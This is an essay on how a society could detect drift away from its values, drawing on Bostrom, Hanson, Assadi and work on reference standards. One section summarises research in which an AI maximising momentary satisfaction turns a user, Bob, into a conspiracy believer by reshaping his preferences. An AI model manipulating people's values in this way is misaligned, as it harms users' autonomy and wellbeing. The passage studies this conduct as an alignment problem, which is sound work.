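# How a civilisation could detect that technological progress is leading it away from human values

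## Bostrom's concern and what detection would require

Value drift is a lasting change in what a society values, or in how well its way of life serves those values, that its members would not endorse on informed reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, has argued since the early 2000s that a whole civilisation could drift in this way while growing richer and more capable. In his scenario, technology improves, the economy expands and organisations become more complex without war, plague or collapse, but the things people cared about dwindle until little or nothing of them remains. The people living through it might never see an emergency, so they would need another way to detect the drift.

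### A disaster with no date

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second condition includes disasters that kill nobody. He sorted the risks into four groups. A bang is a sudden extinction. A crunch leaves people alive but permanently blocks their development into "posthumanity", his term for a condition far beyond present human capacities. In a shriek, posthumanity is reached but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree.

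Bostrom thought two whimpers had significant probability. One was conquest by extraterrestrials, which he was content to leave to later generations. The other was the erosion of human potential, or even of core values, by evolutionary development, which includes economic and cultural competition as well as genetic change. He set out the reasoning in eleven steps and described it as closer to a suggestive narrative than a proof. Although the process might take a long time, he thought present strategy should take account of it because near-term choices could make that outcome inevitable.

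### The Panglossian view

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) accepted that the past few hundred years had brought longer lives, higher productivity, more knowledge and better social organisation. But he denied that this success gives good grounds for expecting biological, cultural and technological evolution to keep leading in desirable directions. He called the belief that it does the Panglossian view, after Voltaire's optimist Dr Pangloss.

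His first objection is that the past may have been luck. He appealed to an observation selection effect, a filter on evidence that arises because somebody has to exist to collect it. Suppose that life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it starts, before any observers evolve. Observers on the remaining 0.1 per cent would all look back on unbroken progress, as would observers in a universe where life nearly always succeeds. Both hypotheses give an observer a probability of 1 of finding a successful past, so by Bayes' rule that finding does not change the odds between them.

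This calculation assumes that one is an observer somewhere. Some philosophers reject this assumption and hold that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. By their rule, the friendly universe becomes much more probable because it has about a thousand times as many inhabited planets. The argument also has a narrower limit that matters more for value drift. The selection effect removes only histories that leave no observers. A society that had grown steadily more miserable since 1700 would still contain people able to record it, so the selection effect does little to weaken the evidence from recent centuries.

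Bostrom's second objection is that a good trend can end, even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable. Humour, friendship and play were adaptive for our ancestors, but nothing guarantees that they will remain so under different competitive conditions. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) preferred the term "technological development" to "progress", because "progress" assumes that growing technological capacity makes things better. That may have been true in the past, with many exceptions, but it could stop being true.

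Bostrom concluded in the 2004 paper that current evidence does not warrant great confidence in the good course, but he did not claim that the bad course is the default. Monitoring is worthwhile under this uncertainty, because somebody already certain of either outcome would learn nothing from it.

### The loose magnet

Ten years later, in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) illustrated how confidence about direction can fail all at once. He described a traveller crossing a forest with a map, a compass and a supply of water. The traveller makes sensible small adjustments, such as working out how much water to pour away to walk faster without running dry. Then the traveller looks more closely at the compass and finds that its magnet has come loose. The needle bears no relation to north, so all the earlier effort to read it more exactly is worthless. Bostrom called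 such a discovery a crucial consideration, meaning one that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts rather than just refine them.

The talk was about how altruists should choose what to work on, and its more formal definition assumes a fixed standard of evaluation. Applying the compass to a society's values therefore takes it somewhat beyond its original use, though I think this is fair.

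Governments guide policy by indicators such as GDP, unemployment and inequality, which Bostrom treated in the same talk as rough proxies for what is good. If these indicators stopped tracking what people value, measuring them more precisely would not reveal it, but checking whether they still track those values could.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of this sort, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation. In the milder version, people stay wealthy while GDP and technology advance quickly, and the prosperity may hide a shift of economic power away from them. The paper argues that humans would not necessarily notice and coordinate to stop this, mainly because companies can turn economic power into influence over politics and culture. That influence is more an obstacle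 to coordinating than to noticing. Prosperity could make the shift harder to notice, but this depends on which figures people watch. In the same scenario, labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, which any competent statistical office could record.

Bostrom did not propose a method of detection. His 2004 paper introduces its discussion of remedies with "Suppose we could foresee" that a bad course is the default, and does not explain how anyone could foresee this. The remedy, in his view, requires global coordination. The paper comes closest to a method in a footnote about people who plan to alter their own minds. They first make "safety pacts", which empower trusted agents to reverse the alteration if those agents believe it has changed them in ways they would not have approved beforehand. Such a pact gives a single person a standard for unwanted change, someone to judge it and a way to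 respond. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later states the corresponding aim for humanity, which is to preserve and ideally improve "our ability to recognize value" and to gain power without corrupting our values, but it gives no procedure for checking whether we are doing so.

### What counts as drift

The safety pact's test of prior approval is too strict for a society. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) uses the example of duelling, which was once the appropriate response to a threat to a man's honour and is now illegal in many countries. A duellist might well have refused in advance to approve a world in which men let insults pass, but few people who understood both worlds would go back. The definition of value drift therefore depends on reflective endorsement, meaning approval of a change that lasts when people have good information,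 time and freedom from manipulation. Even a large change in values passes that test if it is a reasoned change of mind.

Some values may even have to change for life to go well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the best set of values for a society shifts, gradually as a population ages or industry replaces farming, and abruptly after shocks. In that model, a population whose values stayed the same would become less suited to its conditions. But the model stipulates that the best values at each moment are those expected to yield the most utility in the current environment, and real societies have no data that records which values those are.

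The definition also covers a society whose values stay the same while its way of life stops serving them. Its members could give the same survey answers about love, friendship and play for fifty years while having less time for all three each decade. Monitoring only the values people profess would not detect this decline.

Lock-in is a state in which one set of values or institutions becomes very hard to change. Drift can end in lock-in, and a whimper always does, because Bostrom defined it as irrevocable. Lock-in can also happen without drift, since a society could lock in values that its members endorse. Stopping all change to prevent drift would be a poor solution. Bostrom judged a "fossilized world", a completely static society that banned individual experimentation and social reorganisation, to be intrinsically undesirable.

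Sudden catastrophe differs from drift mainly in the evidence it leaves. Survivors of a nuclear war would know that it had happened, but a civilisation might need an index to detect that it was drifting away from its values.

A detector of drift can miss real drift, or it can raise a false alarm when values are stable or improving. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but usually produces more false alarms, and the rarer real drift is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose that ten decades in a hundred contain real drift, and that a monitor catches nine of those ten but also misfires in one out of every ten quiet decades. It will sound eighteen times, and nine of those alarms will be false.

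One might accept that rate because failing to detect real drift could mean losing the whole future. But Bostrom warned that the global authority he thought necessary could increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. A society that created such an authority because of a false alarm could therefore lock itself into something worse than the drift it feared.

### The parts of a detection system

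Detecting drift from human values requires a reference standard, indicators, a way to interpret them, and a timely response. To argue that drift is undetectable, a sceptic needs to show only that one of these requirements cannot be met.

The reference standard is the set of values by which people judge a later state of society better or worse. Bostrom saw the need for such a standard in 2002, when he wrote that we cannot tell which futures are "shrieks" unless we know what is desirable. In 2013 he specified that purely descriptive criteria are enough to identify extinction or permanent stagnation, but that identifying a "flawed realization" requires a value judgement. In a flawed realization, humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.

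Present consensus is not a safe standard for judging futures. Bostrom imagined a fully reliable genie offering humanity any future it wished for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a dismally flawed future that only looked best at the time. But he considered some judgements less contestable than others. Nearly everyone would call it a failure if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers lay unused. A standard can therefore be firm about some outcomes and unsettled about others.

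An indicator is a quantity that people can measure repeatedly and treat as a sign of drift or its absence. The closest Bostrom comes to a theory of indicators is the "signpost" in his 2014 talk. He said a good signpost is visible from afar, so that people can tell whether an action raises or lowers it, and leaves little doubt about whether more of it is better. "Expected value" fails the first test. The number of people in a room fails the second, because it is easy to count but hard to judge whether a fuller room is better. He also found it very difficult to tell whether more economic growth is better. He was choosing signposts for reducing existential risk, but both tests apply equally well to drift.

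An indicator can also be accurate yet fail to show major catastrophes. World population is among the best-known long data series, but as Bostrom pointed out, the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show on it.

Slow change is also hard to detect. Bostrom noted that for most of history, technology developed so slowly that only a comparison across long spans of time could have revealed it, and the detailed records and archaeological dating needed for such comparisons did not exist until fairly recently. Regular measurement can reveal a slow change sooner. If an indicator falls by 0.1 points a year, with independent random scatter of about 1 point around the trend, two readings must be about 28 years apart for the fall to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for distinguishing it from noise. A line fitted through seventeen annual readings reaches the same threshold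 in sixteen years.

Judging what a change in a measure means involves prediction. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing on nanotechnology, argued that societies can prepare for the future without accurate forecasts, through close attention to the present and resilient institutions. Bostrom replied that attention to the present is futile unless we can infer something about the future from present trends. His reply applies fully to drift, which is lasting by definition. A real trend may still be temporary, as when a long rise precedes an equally long fall in a cyclical history. Twenty years of decline in some measure of friendship could be the start of a permanent loss or part of a cycle, and we may not be able to determine which from the data alone. We also cannot determine from the data alone whether the people concerned would endorse the change.

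Finally, the civilisation has to reach this judgement while a response can still work. In 2002 Bostrom thought that an evolutionary process of this kind could be difficult or impossible to stop once it had begun, and that prevention might be the only feasible option. In 2014 he advised people who suspect they are missing a crucial consideration not to act hastily, particularly in ways they cannot undo. These two pieces of advice are in tension, and the most obvious way to follow both is to respond early in ways that a society can later reverse.

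## How competition can move a society away from what its members value

Competition changes which people, firms and customs spread through a society, and it can produce an outcome that no competitor wanted. Bostrom described two bad outcomes that could occur while technology kept advancing. Conscious beings could disappear, or they could survive but lose the activities that make their lives worthwhile. Both outcomes depend on technology that does not exist yet, but they are useful for thinking about detection because they would leave different evidence.

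### Minds that outsource themselves

The outsourcing scenario starts with mind uploading, which means scanning a preserved brain slice by slice, mapping its neurons and connections, and using the map to emulate the brain on a computer. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Meanwhile, engineers learn to isolate single mental faculties, or modules, and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and so earn more, which creates pressure to standardise.

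Uploads then begin to outsource mental tasks they used to do themselves. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts rents an arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module to express its thoughts, and eventually an executive module to inspect its goals and run its personal life. Bostrom compared uploads that keep their own faculties to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans. Such uploads are less efficient than their rivals and lose out to them over time.

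The result could be an economy full of structures more intricate than anything alive today, with nobody in it whose welfare matters. We do not usually think that a multinational corporation has a consciousness beyond that of its staff, or that erasing a piece of code wrongs anyone. If the units that win this competition are much larger or much smaller than a mind, they may have no more moral standing than the corporation or the code. Bostrom feared that such an economy would produce wealth with nobody there to benefit from it, though he had no objection to minds that run on silicon.

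Bostrom acknowledged a weak step in the argument, the claim that separate modules would outcompete whole minds. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module built to fit it, and both only with a matching executive module. The most efficient unit would then be about the size of a human mind, and minds like ours would keep a niche, though he saw no compelling reason to be confident of this. Even if separate modules do outcompete whole minds, concluding that a network of them feels nothing requires a further assumption.

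Much of this process would show up in ordinary commercial records, which could show which faculties uploads outsource and how much more the outsourcers earn than the hobbyists. The disappearance of consciousness might not show up at all, since the modules would do the same work at least as well. A society worried about this outcome would have to watch a proxy, such as the share of personal decisions that people hand over, and would have to start while its members were still conscious.

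### Work without play

In the other scenario everyone stays conscious, but humour, friendship and play stop being adaptive. The fittest way of life might then be constant drudgery to improve what Bostrom called "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Those who gave up play to work would displace those who did not.

This loss would be much easier to see. Time-use surveys would record fewer hours of play and conversation, while output per head would probably rise. Bostrom pointed out that powers that protected such activities might cut them back as soon as they foresaw losing to rivals that did not protect them. So when people give up something they value and name their competitors as the reason, that is evidence of the process, even if nobody has yet been displaced.

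People in rich countries have plenty of leisure even though competition has been going on for a very long time. Bostrom argued that this is because humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our inherited dispositions do not fit present conditions. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but very few men do. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has grown faster because people want few children and because a child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity.

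Uploads, which are human minds running as software, could copy themselves almost instantly, with no childhood, and their population might double in days or less. If copying were unrestrained, the population would grow exponentially, while its resources would grow only polynomially even if the civilisation expanded into space in all directions at the speed of light. Income per upload would therefore fall until it was too low to pay for frequent copying. On this view, we have leisure because we reproduce slowly, and a sharp fall in the time and cost of making a new worker would be a warning that this leisure might end.

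Bostrom also considered a more hopeful argument. Biologists explain some seemingly useless behaviour in animals and people as signals that work because they are hard to fake, just as only a fit peacock can maintain an extravagant tail. Dancing, joking and poetry may advertise health or intelligence in a similar way, so advanced beings might keep them as signals.

Bostrom found this hard to rule out but gave three reasons not to rely on it. First, many displays in nature result from sexual selection, and uploads would reproduce without sex. Second, advanced beings might have easier ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already look at bank statements rather than designer suits, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly. Third, a display can use up a lot of resources without being worth anything in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly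 destroying great quantities of wealth. Future signals might be as lovely as a nightingale's song, but they might also have no beauty at all.

This last reason also matters for measurement, because the hours or money spent on display could stay the same while the displays changed from music into something nobody enjoys.

### Growing richer while losing ground

Bostrom used the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that keep both consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake. He distinguished two ways rivals could outcompete them. The eudaemonic agents might gradually lose their resources to the rivals and die out, as usually happens when one species displaces another. Or they might survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept shrinking.

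An invented example shows how easily people could overlook this relative decline. Suppose eudaemonic agents hold 90 per cent of all wealth and grow 3 per cent richer each year, while their rivals hold 10 per cent and grow 5 per cent richer. After *t* years the eudaemonic share is

90 × 1.03^*t* ÷ (90 × 1.03^*t* + 10 × 1.05^*t*).

| Years | Eudaemonic wealth (start = 1) | Rivals' wealth (start = 1) | Eudaemonic share |
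|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 50 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 77% |
| 100 | 19.2 | 131.5 | 57% |
| 150 | 84 | 1,508 | 33% |
| 200 | 369 | 17,293 | 16% |

After two centuries the eudaemonic agents are about 369 times richer than at the start, and every generation has been better off than its parents. Yet their share of total wealth falls below half after about 114 years. Growth in total wealth would not reveal this decline either, since it speeds up from 3.2 to about 4.7 per cent a year as the faster-growing group comes to hold most of the wealth. The eudaemonic share falls by less than two percentage points in the first decade, so somebody who tracked it would see the direction early but would have to take a small change seriously.

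Whether the falling share is a loss depends on what the rivals use up. Bostrom called the outcome a disaster because the rivals would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. But he allowed that such rivals could be beneficial on balance if they enlarged the total enough, as robots that own property and feel nothing might. Judging a fall in share therefore also requires knowing how much the eudaemonic agents hold in absolute terms, and how much they could have held if the rivals had not taken those resources first.

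Agents with 16 per cent of the wealth keep it only while somebody enforces their property rights, and Bostrom warned that powerful rivals might get laws passed in their own favour. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes a similar loss of political and cultural influence.

### A future that nobody chose

Competition may already have moved human life away from what people value once before. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He judges this by comparing what happens with what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand if they had been in control. A compromise that leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied does not count, and neither does competition set up for a purpose, such as a market designed to make firms serve their customers.

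An evolutionary future could be good even though no one chose it. It counts as value drift only if people would reject the change on informed reflection.

Assadi describes two ways such a future could come about. If technology eventually stopped advancing, whichever practices were advantageous at that point might stay dominant indefinitely. Alternatively, competition might change what the actors themselves want, so that even if they later stopped competing and could choose freely, they would choose according to the altered preferences. This change would be especially hard to detect by asking people, since they would be the ones who had changed. Detecting it would require a record of what earlier generations wanted.

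Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so they could support larger populations. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world to prevent this.

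Assadi, citing Lambert and Larsen, writes that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

The case is suggestive but not conclusive. Assadi presents competition between communities as at least a plausible interpretation of the evidence. He also infers from hunter-gatherers' health that most people would not have chosen to destroy that way of life, but people care about more than health, and there are no surveys of what foragers thought of a settled home or a larger family.

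Even so, the example shows that measuring the health of individuals would have helped to reveal a problem, though only to somebody who could compare farmers with foragers across many generations. Population and food per hectare would both have indicated success.

Assadi acknowledges some evidence from recent history against the importance of competition. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he considers nuclear power generally safer and thinks looser rules would make those countries more competitive. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

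He suspects that this freedom is temporary. Incomes far above subsistence leave room for choice, and rapid technological change keeps altering which institutions are advantageous before selection can eliminate the others. If growth and invention slowed, selection would again have time to eliminate the less advantageous ones. He leaves open whether humanity will choose its future, but names world government, strong coordination and strong defensive advantage as conditions that could allow it to do so.

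### Hanson's cultural drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, agrees that selection has weakened but sees this as the danger. His essay *Our Big Oops* describes cultural evolution as natural selection acting on behaviour that people copy from one another. He calls this process humanity's superpower and thinks we have broken it. His term for the result is "cultural drift", meaning change in shared norms that selection between cultures no longer corrects.

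Hanson pictures each culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cultures grow and multiply within an adaptive region of that space, and shrink and die outside it. The region moves as conditions change, and the points also drift independently. The points as a group can follow the region if there are many of them, cultures outside it die quickly, and neither the region nor the points move too fast.

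He went through these conditions with the podcast host Ivan, in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, and compared the present with the year 1700:

- **Variety.** There were once hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each of roughly a thousand people. Nation-states merged them into one or two hundred national cultures, and over the last century the world's elites have formed something close to a single culture.
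- **Selection.** War, famine and disease used to eliminate a culture that adopted harmful customs. Cultures now rarely die, and the main pressure left is differential fertility, which takes centuries to have its effect.
- **Change in conditions.** The world used to take about a thousand years to double in size. The economy now doubles in less than twenty, so cultures have about a fiftieth of the time to adapt.
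- **Change in the cultures themselves.** Peasants tried to do what their parents had done. Since about 1900 elites and youth movements have set out to change culture deliberately, and Hanson thinks they pay little attention to whether the changes are adaptive.

The theory predicts that some things will get worse, but not everything. Hanson is worried about norms that people find hard to depart from alone, such as how much attention parents owe each child or how late to have children. Such norms improve mainly when whole cultures that hold different versions succeed or fail. Individuals and firms can try out a new tool or business practice on their own, and Hanson thinks this sort of innovation is going better than ever.

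Hanson's figures are rough. When Ivan suggested an index of global cultural variety, Hanson said the hard part would be deciding how to weight the dimensions. He argued that the weighting would hardly matter, since even ten distinct cultures would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands. This is reasonable as a claim about the direction of change, but it does not provide a quantity to monitor.

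The indicator he relies on most is fertility, where he finds drift most plausible. He also finds it believable in rising mental illness and drug addiction, excessive legal complexity and regulation, and overspending on education and medicine. Some of these are more useful as measurements than others. A statistical office can count births, addictions and regulations, but it cannot count excessive regulations until somebody has decided how many would be right.

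Fertility poses a different problem because its decline has more than one possible cause. *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* sets out two main theories. One is that habits that used to be adaptive now misfire. People still pursue pleasure and partners, for example, but contraception means they have fewer children. The other is that cultural evolution has weakened, which slows the correction of such misfires and lets norms drift. Contraception alone could lower the birth rate even if cultural evolution worked well, so the fall in births does not by itself show that cultural evolution has weakened. Slow correction of the misfires would be better evidence.

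Hanson expects population and the economy to peak and shrink, and innovation to stop. He expects small religious groups that double every twenty years, such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), to then become dominant. He put the number of Amish at 400,000 and said another couple of centuries of growth at this rate would make them dominant. Ten doublings in two hundred years would bring them to about 410 million. Reaching eight billion would take nearly three hundred years, and their birth rate and the share of children who stay Amish could hardly fall during that time.

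### Objections to Hanson

Ivan doubted that groups like these would remain separate for so long. Their children have been leaving for the wider society for centuries. European cities lasted a very long time even though more people died in them than were born, so perhaps high-fertility groups could supply low-fertility ones indefinitely. Hanson replied that this works only while there is a large and attractive civilisation to join. Once it had shrunk, people who left the Amish would have no reason to become innovators. His reply depends on the decline going a long way before anything stops it, which is part of what Ivan was questioning.

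Ivan returned to the forecast in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, where he called the collapse of innovation the weakest part of the argument. Hanson bases this prediction on standard growth models, citing in particular the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that his own results "are not a forecast". The cultural evolution scholars Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson think universities and research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson believes Boyd does not know the relevant economics. Ivan accepts that a falling population would tend to slow innovation somewhat, but does not trust any model to predict events in the twenty-second century.

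The rest of the theory does not depend on that forecast. Norms could be drifting into maladaptation even if laboratories stayed productive for ever. But without the forecast, it is less clear how much harm the drift would do, or how soon.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a more basic difficulty, that it is unclear for whom cultural drift is a problem. Hanson asks people to look at their culture from the outside. From that view, if a liberal culture has too few children and the Amish replace it, natural selection seems to be working as it should. Hanson fears losing things such as liberality and several centuries of progress, but these are losses by the standards of the declining culture. He replied that the outside view is meant to show people that their culture is under threat, and that they should care because they value things its successors would discard.

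That reply makes Hanson's position coherent, but it also means that evidence of maladaptation can show only that a culture is unlikely to last. Deciding whether its disappearance would be bad requires a separate judgement about what it contains. The Mises Wire opinion piece *Is Culture Degeneration Biological or Ideological?* objects, with some justification, that Hanson never thoroughly defines cultural decline. It also objects that he leaves no room for people's ideas, which is less convincing because activists with ideas are one of his main causes of drift.

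*Considerations on Cultural Drift* also notes an apparent circularity. Hanson wants to protect some cherished parts of our culture from natural selection, yet he blames our troubles on a culture that resists selection. His solution, he told Ivan, is for people to pick the few things they care about most and package them with adaptive practices, so that the package survives. He would pick open intellectual inquiry.

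Selection on culture may also still be strong, but now favour whatever is easily copied, whether or not the people who copy it leave descendants. Ideas compete fiercely for attention, and they can spread through schools and screens among people who have no children.

### Fitness as a warning and fitness as a threat

Hanson treats maladaptation as the warning sign. He recognises that people may not care whether their behaviour is adaptive so long as it achieves their other goals, but he replies in *Our Big Oops* that "maladaptive lineages go away", and can then achieve nothing further. Bostrom denied that fitness is a sign of worth. He wrote that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogens would have proved fitter, but that would not make the outcome good.

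Hanson's claim that a way of life has to survive to keep doing any good is compatible with Bostrom's claim that survival does not make it good. But they disagree about how to read the evidence. Bostrom sees low fertility as part of what keeps incomes above subsistence, and thinks the danger would come if selection produced people who wanted as many descendants as possible. He mentioned the Hutterites, a religious community that opposed birth control and averaged nine children per woman, as a sign that culture can already push in that direction. Hanson would see high fertility as evidence that a culture is healthy in the one respect that determines whether it lasts.

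The same difference appears in the case of farming. Its spread was adaptive, so a monitor that looked only for maladaptation would have found nothing wrong while people's health declined. *Our Big Oops* suggests that we are now returning to the habits of foragers because the pressures that made us farmers have relaxed. The signs Hanson lists include more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, dominance, work, religion, self-control and fertility. He counts this as drift away from what is adaptive. If Assadi is right that most foragers would not have chosen to become farmers, some of it may instead be a recovery of things that competition took away.

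## Which values to measure against

A society that works less, prays less and has fewer children than its farming ancestors may be decaying or recovering. Records of work, prayer and births cannot settle which, because the answer depends on the reference standard. There are four main candidates:

- the values people held at the start of the period, or V0
- the values they hold at the later date, or Vt
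- the values they would hold after ideal reflection, with better information and clearer thinking than anyone has in practice
- moral truth, if there is any

Adaptive success is not on the list, because it shows only whether a way of life is likely to last.

### Companionship and convenience

Suppose people in a society care about only two things, companionship and convenience. At the start, their way of life scores 10 for companionship and 4 for convenience. Two generations later, it scores 6 and 12. Their values also change. At first they give companionship a weight of 0.7 and convenience 0.3, and by the end the weights have swapped. Under the original weights, the total for the original way of life is the weighted sum V0(10, 4) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The other totals are calculated the same way.

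| | Life at the start (10, 4) | Life later (6, 12) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By V0 (0.7, 0.3) | 8.2 | 7.8 | −0.4 |
| By Vt (0.3, 0.7) | 5.8 | 10.2 | +4.4 |

The society is slightly worse off by its original values and much better off by its later ones, so the two generations could agree on every score and still disagree about whether things had got worse.

The loss measured by V0 is also sensitive to small changes in the weights. If companionship has weight *w*, the total changes by 8 − 12*w*, so life gets worse only if *w* is above two-thirds, and the original weight of 0.7 is only slightly higher. A monitor that reported this threshold would be more useful than one that reported only a rise or a fall, because people could then argue about whether companionship deserves more than two-thirds of the weight.

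A survey of satisfaction would match neither row of the table, since people rate their lives by the values they hold when surveyed. If the scores and weights both changed at a steady pace, satisfaction would dip from 8.2 to about 7.8 roughly three-tenths of the way through, then rise to 10.2. The small early dip would be the survey's only warning. Comparing these scores also assumes that a score of 8 means the same to both generations, which nothing in the example guarantees.

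Economists face a similar choice when they measure the growth of output, because they weight each good by its price and prices change. A Laspeyres index uses base-year prices and a Paasche index uses current-year prices. With the weights above in place of prices, the Laspeyres index falls by 5 per cent and the Paasche index rises by 76 per cent. The Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two, rises by 29 per cent.

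That compromise is reasonable when the two indices are close together. Economists also have a theory of which way each index tends to err, but it assumes that consumers' tastes don't change. When they do, neither index has a fixed standard of living to approximate, and an average of the two represents neither generation's values.

People in the example chose convenience without being forced to, but their choice is weak evidence in favour of Vt if something else shaped their preferences. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that when an AI system can alter the strength or order of people's preferences, their purchases and engagement are not independent evidence that they are better off. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that a system which satisfies preferences it helped to form is shaping people rather than serving them. If the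 companies selling convenience also taught people to want it, those companies helped to form Vt.

### When an AI changes the values it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalised this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent takes actions that move it between states and a reward function scores each step. Their version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a* is then *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and the AI's actions can change θ. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to hold.

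Their main example is Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories. In his natural state Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. One exposure turns him into a believer, who scores further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the AI maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at each moment. If it plans for two steps, it will leave him alone, because exposure gives −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone gives 20. If it plans for three, exposure gives 100 and leaving him alone gives 30, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. By Bob's original values, the three exposures are worth −300.

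Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards that an AI might try to satisfy, and each of them had a cost.

| Standard | Values that do the judging | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person holds at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Those the person holds at the end | Gives free rein to change people, since their earlier objections never count |
| Initial | Those the person holds at the start | Can lock values in, or leave people unhappy with the result |
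| Natural shifts | Those the person would have come to hold without the AI | Gives up on improving that course, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those of the moment, with no influence on how values develop | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic | Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Limits what the AI can do, and can still reward influence such as clickbait |
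| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked out as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The initial standard, V0, can commit people to a life they have come to dislike, even though it looks like the safest protection against drift. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. By his starting values, his AI should push him into poetry. Once he is a poet he dislikes the life, but the AI keeps urging him on because his original self would have wanted it to. A society loyal to V0 could likewise build the world its founders admired for descendants who had come to hate it.

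The natural-shifts standard measures against the values people would have reached without the influence in question, which comparisons of V0 and Vt leave out. This makes good sense for one person and one chatbot. It is much harder to apply to a civilisation, because there is no similar civilisation without AI or mass advertising to compare it with. Values that develop without interference can also still be bad.

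Carroll and colleagues then described a second case with exactly the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic, is glad that it did, and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the later Diana. If they are right, no general formula based only on a person's possible preferences and how those preferences change can give the correct answer in both cases.

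This result rules out a purely statistical test for detection. Data on only what people valued and when their values changed could look the same for corruption and for growth. To distinguish them, we need to know what the change was about or how it happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral judgements shift between sessions. An AI could follow their earlier preferences, their latest ones or some combination, but choosing well requires understanding how the change came about. A judgement reached after considering all the information has a better claim to be followed than one made without doing so.

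Some of the drawbacks in the table would not apply to a detector that only observed. Observation alone would not make people easier to please, although a government trying to raise the detector's readings would have a reason to do so. Other drawbacks would remain. For example, a detector that measured against final values could never show that a completed change had been a loss if the people affected were content with it.

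*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far an AI may shift a person's preferences, both in total over some period and in any single step. A society could likewise track the size and speed of changes in its values without first choosing between V0 and Vt. But the paper's main concern is shifts that leave people worse off, and judging that still requires a standard. A strict limit on speed would also have flagged some of the best changes in values in history.

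### The abolition objection

An institute for detecting value drift in a slaveholding society in 1800 might have taken V0 from the people whose opinions carried weight there, who cared a great deal about property and rank and very little about the freedom of the people they enslaved. Its indicators would then have fallen as abolition approached. It would have reported, correctly by its own standard, that the society was losing its values, and a government that acted on the report would have prolonged slavery.

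Better measurement would not have prevented this, because the standard itself was wrong. The values people hold today may contain errors just as large. This is a serious objection to any plan that protects present values from change, and there are several replies to it.

One explanation is that the institute asked the wrong people. Enslaved people were also members of the society and had their own values. In South Carolina in 1860, they were a majority of the population. A V0 that counted everybody equally might have favoured abolition from the start. Any acceptable standard should include the people a practice harms, but this will not always be enough. The victims may be a small minority, or they may be animals or future generations, who cannot answer surveys. Deciding who counts is also a value judgement, and slaveholding societies got that judgement wrong.

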